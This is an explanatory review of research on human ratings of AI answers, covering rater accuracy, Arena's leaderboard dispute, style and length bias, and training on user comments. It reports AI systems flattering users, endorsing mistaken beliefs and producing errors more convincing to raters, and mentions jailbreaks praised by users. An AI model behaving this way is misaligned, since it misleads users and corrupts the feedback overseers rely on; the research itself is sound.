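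When errors are rare, even raters with this level of skill reject more accurate answers than inaccurate ones. Suppose that 95 of 100 answers are accurate and that people reject 14% of accurate answers and 58% of inaccurate ones, the averages in this survey. They will reject about 13 accurate answers and 3 inaccurate ones, so about four out of five rejections will be mistaken. It is realistic to assume that errors are rare. A 2026 review, *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, found that AI answers in the studies it covered generally contained no major harmful errors, although physicians judged a few potentially harmful. As models improve, a thumbs-down from a layperson becomes weaker evidence that the answer was medically wrong.

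Giving people the means to check an answer helps less than one might hope. In *Trust in Generative AI for Health Information Consumption*, Ahmed, Leroy and colleagues (2026) showed participants a hospital's discharge instructions beside an AI-written version, which was faithful for some participants and had altered medical details for others. In the first experiment, with 338 students, trust was clearly higher for the faithful version. In the second, with 563 workers from the crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk, it was only 0.20 points higher on a five-point scale for a participant with average dependence on AI, even though the altered version had six errors. Printing the altered passages in bold made no difference.

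In both experiments, participants who said they relied heavily on AI distinguished less between the two versions. In the second, the estimates imply that the difference in trust disappears for someone about 0.4 points above average on the five-point dependence scale. This may be partly because some people agree with whatever a questionnaire states, so they would score high on both dependence and trust. But *The Decision to Verify* (2026), a study of people searching for information with a chatbot, found a similar pattern. People who trusted chatbots more were less accurate when the chatbot's answer was wrong and more accurate when it was right.

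### What a rater would need to check an answer

A rater's chance of judging an answer correctly depends on whether the answer can be checked, how long checking takes and how much the rater has to know. These factors vary greatly, even among questions that have a definite correct answer.

When a program crashes, the user sees an error message and needs no expertise to know that it failed. A program that runs is harder to judge, as Wen and colleagues' evaluators found, because it may still fail on inputs nobody tried. A thumbs-down on code is therefore often better evidence than a thumbs-up.

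Someone fluent in both languages can quickly check a translation, but people usually ask for a translation because they don't know one of the languages. They can tell whether the English reads smoothly, but a smooth sentence may still mean the opposite of the original.

A legal claim takes longer to check. If an assistant tells a tenant that a court decision forbids the landlord's fee, the tenant can search to see whether the decision exists. But the tenant would normally need a lawyer to find out whether it applies to this lease, in this state, and whether a later decision has overturned it.

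A rater can check a drug dose against the package leaflet, sometimes in less than a minute, but nothing in the answer prompts the check because "500 mg" looks as plausible as "50 mg". The leaflet also won't settle whether the dose is right for a patient who has poor kidney function or takes another drug that interacts with this one.

A rater who knows the subject can overcome the other difficulties. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) examined 50 conversations in which people had chosen between models' answers. Of the 12 responses with factual claims, 9 contained at least one error. Most errors were plausible, such as a figure that was slightly off or an invented book attributed to a real author. In two cases, the user picked the answer with the most mistakes. But one user, an expert on Italian comics, kept testing the model until it invented something. Most of the conversations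 concerned recommendations, feelings, politics or morals rather than facts, where a rater may be dissatisfied with an answer but no choice is simply wrong.

Rater comparisons from 2025 and 2026 are consistent with this, although they use different tasks and measures. For *CulturalRiddles* (2026), people from many language communities judged whether recent models had solved traditional riddles from the raters' own cultures. The raters had the knowledge they needed, and the riddles had accepted solutions. Their agreement, measured by kappa, ranged from 0.59 for Ukrainian riddles to 1.00 for those in Luganda, a language of Uganda. They agreed less about what kind of error a wrong answer contained.

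Agreement was much lower when raters assessed something more abstract. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025) asked 468 crowdworkers whether assistants' answers supported the user's ability to make their own decisions. An individual's agreement with the average of the others was 0.32 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The paper suggests that crowdworkers may have lacked knowledge of the subject or spent too little time. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared crowdworkers' classifications of texts with those made by the original coders for 14 research papers. The crowdworkers' average alpha with the original coders was 0.20, compared with 0.33 for language models.

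Crowdworkers can disagree greatly with experts about summaries, which a rater can judge only by also reading the original text. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) compared the two groups' ratings of four qualities. On factual consistency, meaning whether a summary agrees with its source, the crowd's agreement with the experts (alpha) was −0.35, which is worse than chance, while an AI judge, Google's Gemma 3, reached 0.65. The crowd's most common score was 4 for all four qualities, whereas the experts' most common score varied, so the crowdworkers may have been giving a general impression instead of checking each quality. But some of the disagreement must come from how people use the scale, because even the AI judges had negative agreement with the experts on fluency, which takes no fact-checking.

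Even experts' labels are sometimes wrong. *Can We Trust the Judges?* (2026) cites a 2022 project that reexamined 80 judgments of factual consistency that its three best automatic measures had all apparently gotten wrong. In 35 of them, the human label was wrong instead. The project looked only at the hardest cases, so experts' usual error rate must be far lower, but a second expert is worth paying for in such cases.

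### The dispute over Arena's votes

The accuracy of ordinary raters became a subject of public dispute in January 2026, when Surge AI attacked Arena's leaderboard. Surge sells human-made data and evaluations to AI developers, so it profits if they decide that free public votes can't replace paid experts. Arena also has a financial interest, because its business depends on people trusting the votes. Sacra's *Neutrality Built Into Arena's Model* calls the public leaderboard the company's core asset.

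In an article, Surge argues that visitors skim two answers for a couple of seconds and choose the more impressive-looking one, which rewards length and formatting. The company says it reviewed 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them. In one of its two examples, the winning answer said that a round 9-inch cake pan is the same size as a rectangular 9-by-13-inch one. The round pan has an area of about 64 square inches and the rectangular one 117, so a visitor with a calculator could have caught the mistake. In the other example, the winning answer misplaced one of Dorothy's lines in *The Wizard of Oz*.

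The two examples show that voters sometimes reward a plain error, which Chiang and colleagues had already acknowledged. Surge's 52% disagreement rate is hard to interpret because Surge doesn't explain how it chose the votes, who reviewed them or how it treated ties. If no voter or reviewer chose a tie, 48% agreement would be no better than chance. If ties counted as a separate verdict, the right comparison is with the graduate students in Zheng and colleagues' study, who disagreed with one another 37% of the time. In that case, Arena's voters would look mediocre but not useless. Surge also gives no data for its claim about how quickly people vote.

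Arena doesn't appear to have answered this critique directly. Its 2025 response to an earlier critique addressed other matters, such as how the site selects models for its contests. Arena's general position is that votes record preferences, which it described as "subjective, diverse, and complex" in an introduction to the site published when the company was called LMArena. It has also written that difficult work such as coding needs more than one measure, because correctness, technical quality and the look of the result all matter.

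The cake-pan vote was valid as a record of preference, but the visitor presumably wanted to know which pan to use and would have voted differently after measuring one. Developers and journalists also read the leaderboard as a ranking of model quality. Arena tells visitors in its FAQ that more votes make the leaderboard more reliable. More votes do reduce the effect of random mistakes, but not of errors that most visitors share.

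### Ranking models is easier than judging answers

Both sides can be partly right because a leaderboard may put models in the correct order even if many of its votes are wrong. Suppose that model A answers a fraction a of questions correctly and model B a fraction b. When only one of their answers is right, a voter picks it with probability q. When both are right or both wrong, the voter picks at random. Model A's expected share of the votes is then

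1/2 + (q − 1/2)(a − b)

A gains q − 1/2 when only A is right and loses the same amount when only B is right. The chance of the first event minus the chance of the second is a − b.

If model A is right 80% of the time and model B 70%, and voters pick the right answer 60% of the time when only one is right, A should receive 51% of the votes. With 40,000 votes, the margin of error is about half a point, so A will almost certainly come first. But someone who relied on a single vote to choose between a right answer and a wrong one would still choose the wrong one 40% of the time.

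The calculation assumes that both models' mistakes are equally convincing. Suppose instead that B's mistakes are more persuasive, so voters pick A's correct answer over B's wrong one only 45% of the time, but still pick B's correct answer over A's wrong one 60% of the time. If the models' errors are independent, A alone is right on 24% of questions and B alone on 14%. A's share of the vote falls to about 47%, so the less accurate model wins, and more votes will only make its lead look more certain. Compared with their earlier versions, the models that Wen and colleagues trained were no more accurate, but their errors convinced more people.

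The small Arena sample from 2024 is more favorable to ordinary raters. Voters preferred GPT-4 Turbo to both weaker models, as the experts did, but by smaller margins. It won 81% of votes against Llama and 76% against GPT-3.5, compared with 83% to 89% in the experts' judgment. Random mistakes should have this effect, because they pull every result toward 50% without reversing it. But GPT-4 Turbo was so much better than its opponents that only very poor voters could have gotten the order wrong.

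Other crowds have failed to rank systems properly. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (2026) analyzed machine-written summaries that both experts and crowdworkers had rated. The experts' scores differed by the system that wrote the summary, while the crowd's depended mainly on which article it summarized. An AI judge's scores correlated 0.55 with the experts' and 0.04 with the crowd's, and a panel of three experts predicted the crowd's scores no better than the judge did. Freitag and colleagues found in 2021 that experts and crowdworkers also ranked machine translation systems in different orders.

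Rating mistakes matter most when two models are nearly tied. According to MIT's *Study: Platforms that rank the latest LLMs can be unreliable*, researchers searched for the most influential votes on several leaderboards. On one, removing two of more than 57,000 votes changed which model came first. On another, which used expert annotators and better questions, they had to remove 83 of 2,575. They chose those votes deliberately, so random mistakes would do less damage, but two models separated by a couple of votes are effectively tied. A provider choosing between two similar versions of its own model will often face a margin that small.

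## Which features of an answer raise its rating without making it better?

Arena's own data gives some support to Surge's complaint that Arena's voters reward length and formatting. In other studies, raters also favored confident wording, citations and agreement with the user. But each of these features sometimes makes an answer better, so its link to high ratings doesn't prove that raters are making a mistake.

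### Length, formatting and tone

In August 2024, GPT-4o-mini, a small, cheap OpenAI model, shared sixth place on Chatbot Arena, ten places above Anthropic's much larger Claude 3 Opus. In *Does style matter?* (2024), LMSYS, the research group that then ran the site, tested whether writing style explained such results.

The group's method, style control, adds differences in style to the Bradley-Terry formula. For length alone, the formula becomes

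P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(s_B − s_A − g × z))

where z is how much longer A's answer is than B's, and g is how strongly voters favor length. LMSYS divides the difference in length by the combined length of the two answers. An extra 20 tokens therefore count for a lot between answers of 20 and 40 tokens, and for almost nothing between answers of 500 and 520. The group adds similar terms for headings, lists and bold type, and puts all the features on a common scale. Fitting the formula to the votes gives a coefficient g for each feature and a new score for each model.

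The regression can separate length from a model's other strengths because the same model's answers vary in length. If model A beats model B more often when A's answer is longer, those extra wins raise the coefficient for length instead of A's score.

Length had the largest coefficient, 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold type. If one unit of z is a standard deviation, which is the usual scaling, an answer one unit longer wins about 56% of votes against an otherwise equal one, and one with an extra unit of lists wins less than 51%. If model A wins 60% of the votes against model B with answers that are always one unit longer, the formula predicts that A would win only 54% with answers of equal length.

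With style control, GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th place to 11th, and xAI's Grok-2-mini fell from 6th to 18th. Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

*Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and colleagues, April 2025) added emoji and tone to the regression. Very enthusiastic answers won 64% of votes against neutral ones, but that figure doesn't adjust for any other advantages they had, such as length. In the regression, the coefficient was 0.029 for a very positive tone and −0.026 for a neutral one, while the coefficient for length was still 0.238. Emoji made almost no difference. Very negative answers beat mildly negative ones 65% of the time, probably because some visitors had asked the model to "roast" them.

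All these results are correlations. As LMSYS points out, a long answer to a reasoning question may win because it explains the steps. In that case, style control takes away points the model earned by giving a better answer. It also can't correct for features nobody has measured.

A single coefficient for length can't fit every kind of question either. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) analyzed votes on models that search the web and found a length coefficient of 0.334 overall but only 0.156 for simple factual questions. Subtracting the average effect would penalize long answers to simple factual questions too much and long answers to other questions too little.

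In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite answers to exaggerate one feature (length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness) while leaving the rest much the same. In one example, a plain sentence about exercise and blood pressure became one about "hemodynamic homeostasis". For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs of an exaggerated answer and a plainer one. The average correlation between having more of a feature and being preferred was −0.12, so people slightly preferred the plainer answers.

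Lists were an exception. Reward models overwhelmingly preferred the versions with lists, and their choices differed from people's on only about 15% of those pairs, so people must usually have preferred the lists too. In a sample of ordinary training data, when only one of the answers had a list, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time.

The experiment suggests that some of the length effect on Arena comes from what longer answers contain. But padding is probably easier to notice when two answers otherwise make the same points, as these did, than when they come from different models.

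### Confident wording

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) tested whether confident wording hides mistakes. The researchers gave several models a hidden instruction to answer either authoritatively or cautiously. Crowdworkers then marked whether each answer contained a factual error, and were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers also checked a sample themselves.

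| Hidden instruction | Crowdworkers found a factual error | Researchers found a factual error |
|---|---|---|
| Answer cautiously | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Answer authoritatively | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers' verdicts put the three styles in the opposite order from the researchers'. The researchers found errors about twice as often in the authoritative answers as in the cautious ones, while the crowdworkers found errors less than a third as often in the authoritative answers. The cautious answers were more accurate partly because they were shorter and made fewer claims.

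The researchers checked 300 answers in five writing styles for factual errors, or roughly 60 per style, so their error rates are uncertain. They also acknowledge that their labels may be somewhat biased. But a gap of 22 percentage points on the authoritative answers is hard to explain by either problem.

Inattention doesn't seem to be the cause either. In an earlier part of the study, the researchers sometimes showed crowdworkers an answer to a different question, and they rated it below the other answer more than 97% of the time. But they also marked these misplaced answers as less factual, even though appearing under the wrong question doesn't make an answer false. Hosking and colleagues suspect that raters form a general impression first and let it influence their judgment of specific errors.

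Assertiveness also correlated with overall quality scores (0.68). Confidence may have made answers seem better, or good answers may have seemed more confident. The models date from 2023 and made many more errors than current ones would, but the errors current models still make aren't necessarily easier to spot.

### Citations

Readers can use a citation to check a claim, so relevant citations make an answer better. Voters on Search Arena, a section of Arena for models with web search, favored answers with more citations. Across about 12,000 votes from spring 2025, the coefficient for the number of citations was 0.209.

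Miroyan and colleagues used a language model to check whether the cited pages supported the claims in about 800 conversations. Voters seem to have rewarded supporting and irrelevant citations about equally (coefficients of 0.29 and 0.27). Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect.

Some of the "irrelevant" pages were on related topics, or said slightly less than the model had inferred from them, so they may still have been of some use to the reader. Answers with many citations may also have been more thorough in other ways. But voters have to open a page and find the relevant passage to tell a good citation from a bad one, and probably few did.

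Voters were less favorable to answers that cited Wikipedia (coefficient −0.071) than to those that cited technology sites (0.073), community platforms such as Substack (0.061) or social media (0.057). This may be partly sensible, though it looks like a poor judgment of reliability. When the researchers read losing answers that cited Wikipedia, they found its articles were often too broad for the question, or out of date when the question was about current events.

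### Agreement with the user

Agreement with the user became the best-known of these features after OpenAI withdrew its flattering GPT-4o update in April 2025, but researchers had already found signs of its effect. For *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's helpfulness data on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy. They then used these comparisons to fit a regression that predicts which answer annotators chose. It was correct on 71.3% of new pairs, about as often as a large reward model trained on the same data.

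No single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about six percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the most predictive features, but annotators also favored truthful answers.

In a second test, crowdworkers saw a user's misconception and two replies, one explaining the mistake and the other agreeing persuasively. They usually preferred the correction, but less often when the misconception was harder to recognize. They had no internet access. The researchers had selected each agreeing reply from 4,096 attempts, so it was probably more convincing than an ordinary wrong answer. The misconceptions were other people's, so the test measured how well the crowdworkers resisted a persuasive argument more than how much they liked being agreed with.

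*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, counts agreement as sycophancy only when the situation calls for correction, qualification or resistance, because a user who is right should be told so. The study used an AI judge to grade how far answers agreed with users' claims in three sets of human preferences. In a check on 299 examples, the judge matched the majority of human labels 92% of the time.

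The table shows the share of comparisons in which the preferred answer agreed with the user more than the other answer did, minus the share in which it agreed less. Community Alignment is a dataset of comparisons by annotators in five countries.

| Claims by the user | Anthropic's data | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 points | +8.6 points | +1.5 points |
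| Valid factual claims | +14.5 points | +14.2 points | +4.1 points |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 points | +23.4 points | −2.3 points |

The overall preference for agreement is weak. On Arena, the winning answer agreed more than the losing one in 28.4% of comparisons and less in 19.8%, with no difference in the rest. Much of this preference is for agreement with claims that deserve it. But Arena's voters favored agreement most strongly on moral claims that the judge considered invalid, where a user most needs to hear an objection.

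Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that how each project collected its votes may explain the differences. Arena's voters choose between answers to their own questions, so an answer that rejects a moral claim may be criticizing the voter. Anthropic's crowdworkers asked questions in the role of a user, so they had less reason to take offense. The two answers on Arena also usually come from different models, so the more agreeable one may have won for other reasons.

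### How people rate flattering advice, and what it does to them

Randomized experiments can separate the effect of agreement from that of these other differences. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three such experiments, with 2,405 American participants in all. In the most realistic one, 800 people each recalled a real conflict with someone and discussed it with an AI model for eight turns. The model endorsed what half of them had done and disapproved of what the other half had done.

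On seven-point scales, people who used the endorsing model rated its answers 0.46 points higher, were 0.61 points more willing to use it again, and trusted it more. They were also about one point more convinced that they had been right, and 0.49 points less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. Assuming most of these relationships were worth repairing, immediate ratings and results moved in opposite directions, as they did in the Microsoft Research writing study.

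The assumption matters because nobody knew who had been right in these conflicts, and some participants may have had good reason to rate the criticism poorly. The other two experiments partly avoid this problem. Their 1,605 participants imagined being someone whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong in a dispute. Participants still rated the endorsing reply higher, by 0.64 points in one experiment and 0.90 in the other. When they wrote to the other person in the dispute, 50% apologized or admitted fault after an endorsing reply, compared with 75% after a critical one.

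One of these experiments also varied the tone, and a warm, humanlike style made no significant difference to the quality ratings or to how right people felt they were. The higher ratings came from the verdict, so a provider couldn't remove the problem just by making its model sound less friendly.

The researchers explain that the experiments had no neutral condition because participants often took a neutral reply as approval. Without one, the results can't show whether endorsement raised the ratings or disapproval lowered them. The experiments also measured what people intended to do after a single conversation or reply, not what they did later. *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, a later reply in *Science*, where the paper appeared, accepts that the experiments establish a causal link but says that questions of method and interpretation remain.

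### Anthropic's study of rated conversations

*Who's in Charge?*, Anthropic's January 2026 study, looked for a similar pattern in real use. Its researchers had an AI model classify more than 500,000 Claude interactions that users had rated with a thumb between late 2024 and late 2025. They looked for three ways in which a conversation could harm a user's judgment:

- *Beliefs*: Claude might confirm a user's theory that the neighbors are spying on them.
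- *Values*: Claude might declare a partner "toxic" when the user asks for a moral verdict.
- *Actions*: Claude might write every message in a romance, and the user might send them unchanged.

In the study, these cases count as "potential" distortion because a transcript usually doesn't show what happened to the user. In a separate sample of 1.5 million conversations from December 2025, Anthropic found severe potential to distort beliefs in about 1 in 1,300, values in 1 in 2,100 and actions in 1 in 6,000.

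Rated interactions with moderate or severe potential for any of the three got a thumbs-up more often than average. The pattern held across all topics, so it doesn't arise just because people rate conversations about relationships more generously than those about code.

Some conversations showed signs that the harm had actually occurred. Approval was well below average when users seemed to have acted against their values or adopted a value judgment that wasn't their own. Some of these users had sent a message that Claude had drafted and then wrote "it wasn't me" or "I should have listened to my own intuition". But approval was above average when users had adopted false beliefs. Among those whose conversations the researchers summarized, most still held the belief, and some had ended relationships or lost money because of it.

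The low approval among users with regrets is less informative than it seems. The classifier often identified these users by their expressions of regret, and someone who has just written "I regretted it instantly" is unlikely to press thumbs-up. People who regretted Claude's advice a week later, outside the conversation, aren't in this group, and they count as satisfied if they had pressed thumbs-up.

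The higher approval of risky conversations has other possible explanations. Users rated whole conversations, so a thumbs-up may refer to a part unrelated to the risk. Nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful answer, and people who want reassurance may rate generously whatever they receive. Satisfied users in emotional conversations may also be more likely to leave a rating. The safer conclusion is that users don't dislike these conversations enough for a provider to spot them from thumbs ratings.

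The researchers also tested whether a reward model had learned to favor answers that undermine the user's judgment. They created 360 prompts designed to provoke such answers, such as a request to confirm a doubtful claim, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 32 answers to each. The reward model then picked the best answer from sets of increasing size. If it favored answers of this kind, it should have picked them more often as the sets grew, because larger sets would contain more of them.

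The share of these answers barely changed. The reward model didn't encourage them much, but it didn't reliably discourage them either. Anthropic had trained it for honesty and harmlessness as well as helpfulness, which may have offset any preference in users' ratings. The prompts were artificial, and the researchers had picked the most provocative from 3,600 candidates, so the result doesn't show how the reward model behaves on ordinary requests.

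### When a preference counts as a bias

Warmth, clarity and brevity are part of an answer's quality. Numbered steps make a recipe easier to cook from, and someone who has just lost a parent may need a kind answer more than a complete one. LMSYS acknowledges that human preference depends on "how you say it" as well as on content. A provider that removed every effect of style from its ratings would lose information about what its users want.

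A feature biases a rating if, of two answers equal in the quality the provider wants to measure, the one with more of the feature gets a higher rating. Whether a preference is a bias therefore depends on what the rating is meant to measure. For example, a preference for warmth is a bias if the provider uses the rating to measure accuracy, but not if it uses the rating to measure how pleasant an answer is.

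Confident wording clearly biased ratings in Hosking and colleagues' experiment, because they had asked raters specifically about factual errors. The effect of length on Arena is harder to classify. It misleads readers who treat the leaderboard as a ranking of correctness, but some of it may reflect better explanations, which are a good reason to prefer an answer. Favoring answers that agree with the user is a bias if the user's claim is unjustified.

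Another useful test is whether raters would keep their preference if they knew more. Someone who prefers an answer for its citations presumably wants them to support its claims, and would change their vote after finding that the cited pages were irrelevant. A reader who likes short answers would probably still like them after checking the facts. But a provider can't always wait for users to find out, since the Claude users who had adopted false beliefs mostly went on believing them.

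Sometimes raters know what they prefer and the provider disagrees. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) found in *What's In My Human Feedback?* that Arena's voters tend to vote against refusals, often in favor of toxic content. A voter who wanted the toxic answer hasn't misjudged it, so a provider that reverses the vote puts safety ahead of that user's preference. When Movva and colleagues relabeled the harmful examples this way, safety improved by 37% with no loss in general performance.

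## Do users' comments and corrections tell developers something other signals miss?

A thumbs-down shows a developer that a user was unhappy with an answer. In a comment, the user can also explain why, and sometimes supplies the right answer. In controlled tests, language models fixed more errors after reading a correction than after reading only that the answer was wrong. It is less certain that training on comments improves answers for other users, because many comments reflect one person's wishes and some are mistaken.

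### How developers find feedback in a conversation

Most comments on an answer are in the user's next message, among ordinary requests. To find them, researchers give a language model the conversation and a description of each type of feedback, and the model labels every user message after the first. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend proposed a common set of labels in 2024. Suppose a user asks how much notice a lease requires, and the assistant answers "30 days". The user might reply with:

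- *Rephrasing*: "I meant the notice the landlord has to give."
- *Correction*: "No, clause 8 says 60 days."
- *Complaint without a correction*: "That's wrong."
- *Request for clarification*: "Are you sure? Which clause is that?"
- *Praise*: "Great, thanks."

A message that moves on to something else, such as a question about the deposit, counts as no feedback.

Language models can be poor at labeling feedback in users' messages. For *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi labeled 109 conversations by hand. On a shared subset, two of them agreed well on which messages were positive, negative or neither (kappa 0.74). But GPT-4o-mini found only 36% of the messages with feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged had none. A larger model did better in *WildReward* (2026). Peng, Qi and colleagues checked 200 of its labels and found that it was right about most of the messages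 it had marked as positive or negative.

Estimates of how common feedback is depend on what is counted. Peng and colleagues examined 10,000 follow-up messages from WildChat, a collection of conversations that users shared in return for free access to ChatGPT. They classed 17% as negative, 1% as positive and the rest as neutral. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* used the same collection but also counted messages that refined or added to the original request. Its results imply that about 36% of follow-ups contained feedback. After the fifth turn, the share was 83%, probably in part because satisfied users had already left.

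### Praise for bad behavior, complaints about good behavior

Liu and colleagues also found that, in both WildChat and Chatbot Arena conversations, the requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average. When they read these requests, they found users praising the model for complying when it should have refused. On Chatbot Arena, many of the praised answers came from "jailbreaks", in which a user tries to get a model to break its safety rules and encourages it when it does.

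In WildChat, requests whose answers users praised scored slightly higher than average on an automatic measure of prompt quality, mainly because 55% of them called for creativity, compared with 24% of random requests. But they were less specific and less often required technical accuracy. A developer who trained on praise alone would therefore learn more about creative requests than about technical ones.

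Complaints can also be unjustified, as when a user objects to a correct refusal. Peng and colleagues found about 572 such complaints while building a training set of 186,000 examples, roughly 0.3% of the total, and corrected their labels. In test cases with unsafe requests, their smaller reward model ranked the proper refusal higher only 28.5% of the time without the correction and 90.4% with it. But the correction also made the model favor refusals too much, and its accuracy in recognizing when a harmless request deserved an answer fell from 97% to 72%.

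### Training on comments: better on short questions, worse on long ones

Liu and colleagues tested whether the content of a complaint is useful for training. They took conversations in which a user had complained and used GPT-4o-mini, which was stronger than most of the original models, to answer the original request again. They generated one set of answers from the request alone and another from a prompt that also included the first answer and the user's complaint. They then trained two small models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, on each set.

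GPT-4 graded the trained models on two tests. MT-Bench has 80 short two-part questions, and WildBench has longer requests from real users, averaging about 500 tokens. Higher scores are better on both.

| Source of conversations and model trained | MT-Bench, without and with complaints | WildBench, without and with complaints |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, Vicuna | 6.53 → 6.68 | 28.7 → 24.5 |
| Chatbot Arena, Mistral | 5.87 → 5.86 | 49.0 → 41.5 |
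| WildChat, Vicuna | 6.38 → 6.86 | 28.0 → 23.4 |
| WildChat, Mistral | 5.77 → 6.32 | 51.7 → 31.8 |

Three of the four MT-Bench scores rose when the complaints were used, but all four WildBench scores fell. Vicuna's WildBench score ended up below 26.0, its score before any training.

Liu and colleagues suggest that this kind of training teaches a model to guess at unstated wishes. If someone asks for a pasta recipe and then complains that it isn't vegan, the training example pairs the new vegan recipe with the original request, which said nothing about being vegan. A model trained on many such pairs may learn to add things nobody asked for. That could improve answers to short, vague questions but worsen answers to long requests that already spell out what the user wants. The explanation is plausible, but the researchers didn't test it.

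### Revisions that saw the complaint

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) argue in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* that comments are more useful than this suggests and that AI judges fail to notice the benefit. They took 1,000 complaints from real conversations and had two models revise the criticized answers, with and without the complaint. Another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, then judged whether each revision resolved the user's issue.

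Gemini 3 Flash, the larger of the two revising models, resolved 89% of the issues when given the complaint and 70% without it. Qwen3-8B, the smaller model, resolved 53% with the complaint and 26% without it.

The researchers also ran a more controlled test, in which they knew what was wrong with each answer. They had a model insert an error into good answers to hard questions, mostly about code and mathematics. In one example, the model changed a database command that deleted inactive users so that it deleted all users. The same model then wrote three comments on each error. One explained how to fix it, one pointed out the problem, and one said only that the answer was wrong.

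Feedback explaining how to fix the error raised the share of repaired answers by 9 percentage points for the large model and 32 for the small one. Feedback identifying the problem raised it by roughly 6 and 17 points, and feedback saying only that the answer was wrong raised it by 3 and 10. A bare "wrong" is similar to a thumbs-down, so these figures roughly measure how much more a comment can convey. They probably overstate the value of comments, because the feedback came from a model that had just planted the error and could describe it and its fix precisely, whereas real users are often vaguer and sometimes wrong.

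An AI judge that didn't see the complaints often preferred the revisions written without them. Don-Yehiya and colleagues looked at the real cases where, according to the first evaluation, only the revision written with the complaint resolved the issue. The judge chose that revision in 34% of the large model's cases and 54% of the small model's.

The judge could detect the planted errors in isolation, preferring the original answer to the damaged one at least 96% of the time. But when it compared two full revisions by the large model, only one of which had repaired the error, it chose the repaired one 55% of the time. The revisions written without a comment made more changes to style, which may have made the judge less likely to detect the error.

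### How far to trust the resolution rates

The figures for real conversations are much weaker evidence than those for planted errors. The model that judged whether an issue was resolved was shown the complaint and asked whether the revision had addressed it, which favors revisions written with the complaint in view. If the user's complaint was mistaken, a revision that followed it could still count as a success.

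The model's verdicts on real complaints also agreed poorly with a human's, with a kappa of 0.24 on 63 cases, compared with 0.81 for planted errors. This casts particular doubt on the finding that the judge preferred unresolved answers, because the model's wrong verdicts are concentrated in the cases selected for that finding. Suppose both revisions resolved the issue in 1,000 cases, and the model wrongly failed 10% of revisions at random. In about 90 cases, it would pass only the revision written with the complaint. A judge that preferred the other revision in those cases wouldn't be making a mistake.

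Many complaints also apply only to the user who made them. Before the experiment, Don-Yehiya and colleagues had a model decide whether each complaint would improve the answer for other people asking the same question, and it kept only 47.9% of them. A human reviewer agreed with most of its decisions. The rejected complaints may help a model adapt to one user, but a developer shouldn't train a general model on them.

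### Where the two studies really conflict

Both studies found that a model can act on a user's comment, and that an AI evaluator that doesn't see the comment tends to prefer answers written without it. Liu and colleagues used a reward model to compare new answers written with and without the user's complaint. The reward model preferred the answer based on the complaint only 19% of the time for Chatbot Arena and 9% for WildChat when the complaint was hidden from it, compared with 48% and 44% when the complaint was shown.

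Liu and colleagues treat these verdicts as evidence that comments don't reliably improve answers, while Don-Yehiya and colleagues treat them as the evaluator's mistake. Each reading fits some cases. An evaluator that sees only a request for a pasta recipe has no reason to prefer a vegan one. But preferring the command that deletes every user is a mistake, whether or not the evaluator has read the complaint.

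A biased judge could also explain part of the drop on WildBench, since GPT-4 graded that test. But GPT-4 graded MT-Bench too, where the complaints mostly helped. Don-Yehiya and colleagues didn't train any models, so their results can't show that Liu's models would have done better under a fairer judge. A direct test would repeat Liu's training with only the complaints that apply to other users, and grade the models' answers by checking facts or running code.

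### Evidence from other training experiments

A few experiments have used tests that don't depend on an AI judge's preferences. In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) trained models directly on users' follow-up messages. The model processes a recorded answer twice, the second time with the user's next message included. If seeing that message makes a word in the answer more or less likely, training shifts the word's likelihood in future answers in the same direction. For example, if a user asked for "YES or NO", got a full sentence and complained, training makes the extra words less likely.

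Four models improved by 0.2 to 1.3 percentage points on IFEval after training on 14,000 WildChat conversations selected for feedback. IFEval uses a program to check whether answers follow instructions such as a word limit. It has about 540 prompts, so even the largest gain is about seven more correct answers. The paper also warns that users could steer a model toward unsafe behavior through repeated feedback.

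*The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, a Meta study, made a comparison much like Liu's. The researchers trained a model on rewritten answers and had an AI judge compare its answers with ChatGPT's originals. The model won 32.5% of comparisons before training, 46.3% after training on rewrites that ignored users' comments, and 52.0% after training on rewrites that used them. Most of the gain therefore didn't depend on the comments. The comments added only about half a point on one standard test and about one point on another. Almost all of the improvement disappeared without a reward model to filter out poor examples.

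Peng and colleagues found a clearer advantage when they used comments to train a reward model instead of a chatbot. On a test in which the wrong answer has the more attractive style, their larger model picked the right answer 69.7% of the time, compared with 62.8% for the best of eight conventional reward models, trained mostly on pairwise preferences. But their model was no better than the conventional ones at predicting which answer people would vote for. That would make sense if users complain about an error when it gets in their way but overlook it when they only have to pick a winner. Some of the advantage may come from the newer language model they started with rather than the comments.

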